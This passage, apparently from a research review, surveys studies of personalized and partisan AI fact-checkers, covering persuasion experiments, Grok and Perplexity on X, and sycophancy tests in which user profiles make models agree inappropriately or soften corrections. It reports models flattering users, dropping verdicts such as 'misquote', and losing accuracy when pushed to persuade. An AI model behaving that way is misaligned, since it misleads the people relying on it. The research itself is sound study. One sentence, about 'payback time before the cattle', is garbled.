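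A newer experiment found a much larger effect from giving the chatbot physiological data. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, people rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, including conversations after the researchers had revealed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

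This study properly compares conversations with and without personal data, but it had only 24 participants. Along with the measurements, the chatbot also got instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions in the conversations with personal data, and a more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even if the heart rates were made up.

### Facts persuade, but accuracy can suffer

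Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each model a position on a political question and told it to persuade people, not to check facts. Most such positions are neither true nor false, and the model had no verdict to reach, so the 8.5 points don't estimate how well a correction works. The evidence on which methods of persuasion are effective does carry over to fact-checking, because the researchers compared eight randomly assigned sets of instructions. The table shows seven of them. Its claim counts come from the third experiment and include only claims a fact-checker could look up.

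| Instruction to the model | Opinion change compared with the basic instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Argue as in a debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Appeal to social norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

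Asking for facts instead of giving the basic instruction increased persuasion five times as much as adding personalization did. Of these strategies, moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of values the listener already holds, is the closest to identity tailoring, and it made the models less persuasive. One likely reason is that appeals to values replaced evidence, since the models made only half as many factual claims as with the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the number of claims can't fully explain the differences, because appeals to social norms contained many claims without increasing persuasion.

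This suggests that a fact-checker should put the payback time before the cattle. It is consistent with the conspiracy dialogues, in which a model changed beliefs much less when it argued without evidence.

Letting people reply also changed opinions far more than using a profile did. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. The messages still had about two thirds of the effect of the conversations.

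Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Another model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

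Training had similar effects. Open models became 2.3 points more persuasive when a second model picked the replies it predicted would persuade best, but their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personalization changed opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

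The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of pushing models to state more facts than they could reliably get right. That's fairly good news, since it means a developer could remove the errors without losing much of the models' persuasive effect. These models are also more than a year old, and a fact-checker that can look things up may avoid many of the mistakes.

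A fact-checking team that tests different versions of its chatbot and keeps whichever changes users' beliefs most could end up with a less accurate version. It wouldn't notice unless it separately checked whether the chatbot's claims were true.

### The cost of a wrong profile

Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can do more harm than tailoring it to the right one does good. Caffier and colleagues tested this with appeals for cancer charities in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person saw six short social media posts, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by humans, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young,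 non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the second experiment, matched posts raised more money than generic ones (13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%), but in the first there was no significant gain. Persuasiveness ratings for GPT-4.5's posts were more consistent across the two experiments. In the second, people rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7, its matched posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. In the first, which used the same AI posts with different readers, matched posts again had no advantage over generic ones, and mismatched posts were rated clearly lower.

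People rated the human-written posts about equally whichever profile the writers had in mind. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed its instructions more thoroughly than the human writers did, which made it more obvious that its posts were meant for someone else. If so, the ability that makes language models attractive for tailoring also has a drawback.

The mismatched profiles were wrong in every respect, which makes this close to a worst case. A real profile is more likely to have one or two mistakes, so the penalty should be smaller. But mistakes are common when a system has to guess the profile, as it did in *MisinfoEval*.

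The size of the penalty may not carry over from charity appeals to corrections. But if the rancher sold his herd years ago and now works as an accountant, mentioning calves and pasture probably won't make him trust the figures.

### What tailoring does to the text

The texts that models actually produced suggest that changing only the delivery is harder than it sounds.

GPT-4 adapted the style of its explanations to stereotypes about the reader, though nothing about the headlines justified this. Gabriel and colleagues changed one attribute of the reader at a time. Switching from conservative to liberal made almost no difference to the explanations' length, readability or formality. But changing the reader's race from white to black lowered the researchers' formality score from 78 to 71, and calling the reader "educated" raised it to 96.

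Tailoring can also remove evidence from a correction. One false headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, then director of an American infectious-disease research institute. GPT-4's generic explanation was that any serious legal action against such a prominent official would have been major national news. Its version for a young, "uneducated", conservative white man said that there was no evidence and advised him, "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate." Both versions rejected the headline, but the tailored one left out the specific reason. This is only one pair of explanations, though the researchers chose it as an illustration.

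The tailored corrections by Dell'Oglio and colleagues could even lose the verdict. One correction addressed the claim that Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, had said he didn't need the COVID-19 vaccine because he was healthy. Full Fact's summary begins by calling this a misquote. Bourla had said that he didn't want to be vaccinated ahead of more vulnerable people, and he later had both doses. The researchers print three tailored versions, all for agreeable personalities, and none contains the word "misquote". One calls the claim a "partial representation" of the interview. Another says only that Bourla "shared his thoughts", without telling the reader that the quotation is wrong.

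The model had instructions to adjust tone, emotional appeal and emphasis without altering the facts. Each of these versions, like the softened answer to the rancher, would pass a check of its individual statements. The profile may not have caused the softening, since a rewrite without a profile might also have dropped the word.

A partial remedy is to settle the content before adapting the style. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, tested this in three experiments with 618 participants. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness, choosing its own arguments. People preferred the message written for their own personality in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. The messages differed in substance as well as style. The smartwatch advertisement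 for people low in openness described health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch a work of art.

In the second experiment, the researchers specified the main features every message had to mention and let the model vary only the style. Matching the reader's personality then made a difference for several traits and topics. A fact-checker could work the same way, settling the verdict and the essential evidence first and letting the profile affect only the wording. That limit would have to be strict, because the Pfizer corrections also started from a fixed summary.

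Matching may still bring only a modest gain compared with choosing a good message for everybody. In the first experiment, readers overall strongly preferred the down-to-earth flu message to the one for people high in openness, and this preference was larger than the only personality effect the researchers found. A chatbot could use the down-to-earth version for everyone without knowing anything about them.

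## Experiments and field data on fact-checkers that share the user's politics

A comparison with calves may not help much if the rancher thinks the chatbot sides with the people who want a wind farm next to his land. Political matching would give him a fact-checker that seems to be on his side. But a partisan persona or list of sources could change the verdict as well as the delivery.

### Two chatbots with opposite politics

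The most direct test is the experiment by He and colleagues, who built left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Across two studies, 705 Americans each read eight recent political headlines and rated their trust in them on a five-point scale. Half of the headlines were true, and half were favourable to Democrats. Participants then questioned a chatbot about every headline for as long as they liked and rated the headline again.

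In the first study, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four, in random order. In the second, 293 people chose a chatbot and used it for all eight. The researchers showed participants examples of each chatbot's sources, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and coloured badges in the answers marked each source as left or right. Participants weren't told outright what the chatbots' politics were, but most recognised the difference.

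| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, assigned chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about as much as it rose after a correct confirmation. People were more resistant when a chatbot endorsed a false headline, but their trust in it still rose. The figures for wrong and inconclusive verdicts are less precise because those verdicts were much rarer. Some of the change in trust may come from asking people to rate a headline again right after an answer about it, since no comparison group talked to a chatbot about something else.

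He and colleagues found that the chatbot's perceived politics had no effect on readers' trust in false headlines. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot appeared to share the reader's politics, but they describe that effect as negligible.

Matching mattered in one narrow case, which was a true headline far from the reader's own politics. An example would be a true story that flatters Democrats, read by a committed conservative. Trust in such headlines rose less if the reader also saw the chatbot as politically distant. The researchers measured both distances on a seven-point scale, and in their regression each additional point of distance between reader and chatbot changed trust in true headlines by

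0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline)

For a headline two points away, distance from the chatbot has almost no effect on trust. For a headline four points away, each point of distance from the chatbot lowers trust by about 0.1 points, compared with an average gain of 0.93 from a correct confirmation.

Even this result only weakly supports matching. When the researchers compared the groups directly, the only significant difference was between chatbots that readers saw as distant from their own views and those they saw as somewhere in the middle. Chatbots that readers saw as close to their views did no better than those in the middle, so a fact-checker that comes across as moderate might do just as well.

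The measure of political distance is also somewhat unreliable. People rated the chatbots' politics at the end, so disliking an answer may have led them to place the chatbot further from their own views. The study also lacked a neutral chatbot with unrestricted sources, which would have been the most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to build a partisan one.

### How partisan sources affect accuracy

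Across the two studies, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 90 to 91% of the false headlines it checked and 88 to 91% of the true ones. For the right-leaning chatbot, the figures were 85 to 91% for false headlines and 80 to 86% for true ones.

Restricting a chatbot's sources could cause mistakes. Suppose a true story embarrasses a Republican politician. If right-leaning outlets ignore it, a chatbot that can search only those outlets finds nothing and answers "Unverifiable". If they print only the politician's denial, it may answer "False". A chatbot limited to left-leaning outlets could make the same mistakes about a story that embarrasses a Democrat.

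Both mistakes would lower accuracy on true headlines, where the right-leaning chatbot did worst. The false headlines were easier to get right because the researchers had taken them from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and both chatbots had to cite such a site where possible. Most of the true headlines came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and fact-checking sites may never have covered them. These figures therefore probably overstate how accurate a chatbot would be without access to fact-checking sites, or on a rumour that nobody has checked yet, because it would have less to correct its partisan sources with.

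He and his colleagues changed the persona and the sources together, so their data can't show how much each contributed to the gap. But the evidence a model is given does seem to matter. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Political matching also selects evidence, but by partisan leaning, which is a poor guide to whether a source has the answer.

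When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates took the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. Most conservatives therefore ended up with the less accurate fact-checker, and the benefit of sharing its politics was too small to detect in most conditions. Over a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning one, though, so people don't always pick the fact-checker that shares their politics.

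Each chatbot gave nearly the same verdict on a headline regardless of who asked. The model had no profile of the user, so this isn't strictly verdict drift. But if a platform sends conservatives to one chatbot and liberals to another, users' politics still affect which verdict they get.

Letting people choose their chatbot didn't bring conservatives and liberals closer together either. They started with similar trust in the headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, but after the chosen chatbots correctly confirmed these headlines, conservatives trusted the headlines somewhat less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites like Snopes may explain part of such differences. If so, the sources that helped keep the right-leaning chatbot accurate may also have made it less convincing to conservatives.

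### Wrong and unsure verdicts in an early experiment

An earlier experiment studied the effects of a fact-checker that was good at spotting false claims but bad at confirming true ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants had to view ChatGPT's answer under each headline, some could open it with a button, some saw fact-checks by humans, and a control group saw only the headlines.

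ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false, and was unsure about 13.

Discernment didn't improve in either ChatGPT group, measured here as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Among people who had to view ChatGPT's answers, it was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

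DeVerna and colleagues separated the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. Compared with the control group, belief was 12.8 points lower for the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and 9.1 points higher for the two false headlines on which it gave an unsure verdict. Two headlines are too few to generalise from confidently, but the result is a reason to be wary of answers like the softened one to the rancher, because readers can mistake a hedge for partial support.

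He and colleagues, by contrast, found that their chatbots' "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered average trust in false headlines by about half a point or more. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's unsure answers often included phrases such as "It is possible that", while the newer chatbots opened with an explicit label and had searched for evidence first. A fact-checker that can't reach a verdict should probably say so plainly at the top. Even that may do some harm, because the label also lowered trust in true headlines among people using the assigned chatbots.

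The accuracy of He and colleagues' chatbots shows that ChatGPT's poor record on true headlines is out of date. People still seem just as ready to follow a wrong verdict.

### An AI trained on the user's own verdicts

A fact-checker that shared all of a user's views would repeat the user's verdicts. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, built something close to this: an AI that learned from one person's ratings of posts to predict whether that person would call other posts accurate. Its only information about whether a post was true came from what the user believed. They imagined it as a first filter for a social media feed, or as a prompt to think again before sharing something.

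Participants rated 78 tweets about COVID-19 as accurate or inaccurate, in three sets of 26. After the first set, the researchers trained two identical models on each person's ratings. During the second set, one model made predictions that the person couldn't see. During the third, the other model's predictions appeared beside the tweets. Both models kept retraining as new ratings came in. The researchers divided the tweets randomly between the second and third sets, so neither model should have had an easier task.

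The 50 people in this analysis agreed with the hidden predictions 65.6% of the time and with the visible ones 74.7% of the time. Disagreements fell by about a quarter when the predictions were visible, even though participants knew that the AI was imitating them and that their job was to correct it. The set with visible predictions always came last, so part of the increase in agreement could come from people's ratings becoming more predictable with practice.

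The gap between visible and hidden predictions widened as the models retrained. The task took only about an hour, so the experiment can't show what months of use would do. But the problem could grow, because when a user goes along with a wrong prediction, that rating becomes training data, and the next predictions will lean further in the same direction.

The AI's influence disappeared on tweets for which people wrote down reasons for their rating. They agreed with the visible predictions on those tweets about as often as they had agreed with the hidden predictions in the second set. However, participants had to explain only three ratings in each set and could choose which ones. They were more likely to explain ratings they felt confident about, which the AI may have influenced less anyway. But they also changed their initial rating more often on the tweets they explained, which fits the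 idea that writing reasons made them think again. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' analyses were exploratory, and a firmer test would randomly select the ratings people had to explain.

The experiment measured agreement with the AI, so it doesn't show whether people became more or less accurate. Many participants thought such a tool could be useful for filtering out obviously false posts. Others objected to the whole idea, including one who wrote, "I would prefer the truth, just finding it is hard".

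### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok or Perplexity to fact-check posts on X between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a later version of the paper has 1.56 million. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Participants in He and colleagues' second study made similar choices, but between chatbots that the researchers had assigned opposite political personas.

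Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, so Republicans who asked Grok did not necessarily get verdicts that favored their side. Professional fact-checkers and crowds had shown the same pattern in earlier research. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats.

The verdict still depended partly on which chatbot people asked. On posts that both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. If Republicans ask one and Democrats the other, the two groups can get opposite verdicts on the same post even if neither chatbot is sycophantic.

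Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In the later version, which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers about as often (57.9%) as they agreed with each other (59.3%). The low agreement among professionals suggests that many posts on X have no clear verdict, or at least none that fits a rating scale well, so a 58% agreement rate doesn't mean a 42% error rate.

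People use Grok for more than fact-checking. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a sample of 169,137 exchanges in many languages from March to May 2025. About 18% were requests to verify something, and 37% were requests for information. Another 12.5% fell under "debate", which includes asking for arguments to support a view. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, list "truth arbiter", "advocate" and "adversary" among Grok's roles. Users who want an advocate may be happy with a sycophantic answer.

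In Bobek and colleagues' data, 76.8% of users invoked Grok only once. Some of them will have used it more often, because the researchers had only a sample of the exchanges. Still, much of this use looks too occasional to produce the growing influence that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues observed. Grok's replies usually reached small audiences, so in most cases they mainly affected the person who asked.

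More recent data show that much of Grok's fact-checking consists of confirming true claims. Wack and Warren collected a random tenth of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that asked Grok questions such as "is this true". Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. In a dataset from 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true", but those organisations choose what to check, while Grok answers whatever people ask.

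The 51.4% depends on Grok's own judgment. To check those judgments, Wack and Warren had Perplexity assess a sample of the posts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. It could also resolve 167 of the posts on which Grok had given mixed verdicts, and it judged 100 of them accurate, so some of Grok's hedging may have left people unsure about true claims. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, which makes it hard for users to notice a wrong verdict.

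This is why accuracy on true claims matters so much for a matched fact-checker. About half of the posts people question on X may be true. The right-leaning chatbot in He and colleagues' studies failed to confirm 14 to 20% of true headlines, either by giving a wrong verdict or by answering "Unverifiable".

### Chatbots and Community Notes

X already had a system, Community Notes, designed to avoid one-sided fact-checks. Volunteers write notes about posts and rate each other's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people with a range of political views find it helpful. This requirement makes the system slow. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a displayed note. Under the rules, notes saying that a post is *not* misleading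 can't appear publicly, however helpful other volunteers find them.

Chatbots may be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Other changes on X at the same time could have contributed to the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that got attention from Grok users and those that got notes, and they see the two systems as complementary.

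If chatbots replace Community Notes, X will lose a check that requires agreement across political lines. A chatbot's answer has to satisfy, at most, the user who asked for it.

### When people know who made the correction

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity.

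This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's politics hardly matter. One possible explanation is that their chatbots were new to participants, who could judge them only by their answers and a list of sources. Grok has a well-known owner, Elon Musk, and people may bring their opinion of him to its fact-checks, which is harder to change than a chatbot's persona.

A chatbot may be able to reach Republicans without sharing their politics. Hegemann tested this in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, using 1,450 Republicans and a simulated Facebook-like feed in September 2025. The posts endorsed statements Donald Trump had actually made, 12 of them false and five true. Some posts had no label, and others had a label attributing the fact-check to AI, other users or independent fact-checkers.

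Participants who engaged with at least one post liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the unlabelled false posts. The AI label lowered this engagement by 2.3 percentage points, the label from other users by 2.1, and the label from independent fact-checkers by 1.0, which was not statistically significant. The AI label's advantage over the fact-checker label held up in the robustness checks, but the user label's advantage did not. Taken together, the labels also widened the gap in engagement between true and false posts by 2.9 points, so they didn't simply make people avoid political content.

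These effects are small and concern behaviour, not belief. A comment calling a post nonsense counted as engagement, just as an approving one did. When Hegemann included the people who never engaged, the fact-checkers' label also had a significant effect, of 1.5 points. The results therefore suggest that Republicans respond somewhat less to human fact-checkers but don't ignore them.

Hegemann (2025) suggests in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* that Republicans may see AI as less biased than either human source, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Its label also didn't name a particular model, and the same people might respond differently to a label from a company they associate with one party, as Renault and colleagues' participants did to Grok.

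## Tests of whether models change their answers when they know the user

He and colleagues' partisan chatbots gave nearly the same verdict to everyone, but the chatbots had no information about the people asking. Many chatbots now store information about their users. To test how this affects answers, researchers ask a model the same question with and without information about the user, then score the difference between the answers. These tests need no human readers, so one study can cover thousands of questions and a dozen or more models.

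Let y be 1 if an answer agrees inappropriately and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of a profile is then

effect = mean over questions of [y(with profile) − y(without profile)]

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, and the profile turns ten corrections into agreements and four agreements into corrections. The average effect is 6 percentage points, although the profile changed 14 answers. The average shows how much the profile shifts the model towards agreement overall, but it can understate how often the verdict depends on who is asking.

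Answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the user. Models' answers vary at random, so researchers average over many questions. A profile also adds text to the prompt, and any added text might change an answer. The better studies therefore also test the model with another person's profile, or with text that isn't about a person.

### A profile that fits the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta ran the most carefully controlled of these tests. They had a language model write 3,298 messages that might come from 953 invented people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long chat history. Each message made one claim and tried to win agreement, for example through flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. The claims were about facts, morals, the users themselves, their work and plans, or the nature of AI.

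Every claim was labeled for validity before any model answered it. Unverifiable claims were divided into those that a model has no reason to dispute, such as a user saying that his boss yelled at him, which is probably true, and those that it does have reason to dispute, such as a user saying that large groups of people are secretly coordinating against him. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the label and the reasons for it along with each answer, so it didn't have to determine whether the user was right. Its judgments matched those of human graders on 92% of 299 answers and 93% of another 99.

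Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in about 22% of their answers on average. With a matching profile directly before the question, they did so in about 29%, a rise of 6.97 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 7.4). Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The other versions of the test help explain the rise. The long conversations in the table were about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or more than 20,000 words.

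| What the model saw before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long conversation with the user | +1.70 |
| A long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| The user's profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
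| The user's profile, then the conversation with the user | +3.53 |

A profile evidently has little effect unless it is relevant to the question. If the rancher asks about turbines and the chatbot has loaded a city accountant's profile by mistake, the answer will probably be much the same as with no profile. But somebody else's conversation raised inappropriate agreement at least as much as the user's own. Perhaps personal chat makes a model more accommodating, whoever the chat is with. A conversation that was only about a tenth personal had a similar effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 2.4 points.

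The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. It added 3.87 points to the result of the conversation alone after the technical conversation, but only 1.82 after the conversation with the user. The conversation with the user may already have given the model the information in the profile. The technical conversation contained nothing about the user, so distance or the businesslike tone probably contributed to the drop there.

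This is a concern for fact-checking because a chatbot that loads a stored profile at the start of each chat places that profile right next to the first question, and someone checking a claim may ask only one question.

For factual claims alone, the most relevant type for a fact-checker, inappropriate agreement rose by 5.15 points from 16.57%. This means that models failed nearly a third more often to challenge claims they should have challenged. The researchers didn't test whether the effect really differs between types of claim. The increase was practically the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, even though agreement could do more harm when the stakes were high.

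The user's phrasing seems to have affected the models' answers more than the profile did. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they wanted validation or considered the matter settled, compared with 14.0% of messages that invited criticism.

The headline rate also misses some changes. On the grader's seven-step scale, all 14 models moved towards agreement, by an average of 0.47 steps. Models that rarely agreed inappropriately often moved from a soft challenge to a neutral answer, which didn't count as a failure, so even Claude 4.6 Opus's verdicts may have shifted more than its 0.3-point change suggests.

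Other features of the test probably make the problem look worse than it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect smaller effects with real users, because their invented users state preferences more clearly than real people do and the questions deliberately touch on those preferences. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem before answering. A fact-checker might well use reasoning, but the study didn't test whether that would help.

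### Real conversations and stored memories

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models using real people's conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students each sent a chatbot about 90 queries, asking whatever they normally would. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, with and without these conversations as context. In another version, the models got a memory profile that a language model had distilled from the same conversations.

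The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, other users had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
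|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

These increases are much larger than most in the Meta study, but the memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. The raw conversations had no such instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 45 points came from the profile itself. The exact sizes are also uncertain because the regression, as Jain and colleagues write it, has separate terms for men and for liberals. The changes in the table therefore strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither. The separate terms were not significant, so the changes were probably similar for the others.

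Jain and colleagues found that conversations unrelated to the user also increased sycophancy in some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease after a conversation made up of maths, science and coding problems. Jain and colleagues used general information and writing tasks instead, which may explain the different results, but the difference in models could matter just as much.

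The students also read short explanations of government policies on ten topics, such as immigration and climate change, and rated how closely each reflected their own politics. Having the conversation made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it couldn't infer those views at all. Most of the students (71%) called GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions of their politics at least somewhat accurate.

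In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, excerpts from earlier conversations, both or neither. A judge model rated the answers' resistance to sycophancy on a five-point scale. In their analysis of 800 ratings, the profile alone lowered resistance by 2.08 points and the excerpts alone by 0.56. Across the 13 models, personal information reduced resistance by 61.7% on average.

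The study's most convincing test reversed the preference in the user's profile. If the profile had favoured A over B, it now favoured B over A, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. That makes it hard to argue that the models would have slanted their answers the same way for everyone. The size of the overall drop is less reliable, because the judge scored how far each answer had moved from a generic one towards the user's preferences. Unlike a validity-aware grader, it could penalise harmless tailoring.

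In all three studies, a short profile generally changed models' answers more than the conversations it was based on, with Llama 4 Scout as the clear exception. This matters for how developers store memories. A summary such as "cattle rancher, opposes the wind farm next door" takes up much less space than a year of chats, but it also condenses the user's side of the argument into one line.

### Identity against opinion

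A chatbot can infer what a user wants to hear from opinions the user states or from other information about the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 13 models.

Researchers wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. In one, investment in new renewable energy projects rose 22% and factories' spending on compliance rose 12% after air quality standards became stricter. The 13 models tested had to comment on each item in no more than 200 words. Some prompts also described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some included a first-person opinion, and some did both. Three language models, including two of the 13, then rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

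Given only a user's group identity, all 13 models shifted their answers towards the politics they associated with that group. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users, which ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Stated opinions also moved most models towards the user's view, but the models that shifted most were different. Llama 3.3 70B, which hardly reacted to identity, had the largest gap for opinions at 10.3 points, and Mistral Small had a gap of 8.3. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion, with a gap of −5.2.

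Across the 13 models, those more easily swayed by a user's stated opinions tended to be less easily swayed by knowing who the user was (rank correlation −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few models. A test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi K2.5 look almost immune to sycophancy, although it was the model most easily swayed by knowing who the user was.

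When prompts included both the user's identity and opinion, answers shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which is less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points the separate shifts would have added up to. When identity and opinion conflicted, some models' answers followed the stereotype. If a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted to the right, by almost 7 points each. A rancher who wants the wind farm could therefore get an answer meant for one who opposes it. The figures for these combined prompts are rougher because the judges agreed less about the answers.

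The judges also marked comments that treated one side as the only defensible one, or left out one side's facts.

| Information about the user | Treats one side as the only defensible one | Leaves out one side's facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that answers based on the user's identity look balanced even though they have shifted, which makes this form of sycophancy harder to notice. This fits most of the answers, since 70% did not treat one side as the only defensible one, but one-sided answers still became clearly more common. Part of the balanced look may come from the prompt, which removed the most obvious clue that an answer had been tailored by telling the models not to mention the user's persona or social category.

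Each identity cue also included a summary of the group's demographics and politics, so the models didn't have to infer what its members believed. The results don't show what a model would infer if told only that someone keeps cattle.

### The disagreement over factual questions

So far, personal information has mostly made models more agreeable. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that the effect depended on the question and was small for factual questions.

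In one study, nine models answered 999 multiple-choice exam questions in law and philosophy, each with ten options. The user wrote "I strongly believe the answer is" and named a wrong option, and the model had to reply with a single letter. In the personalized version, the prompt also contained a randomly chosen persona with an age, education, income and personality.

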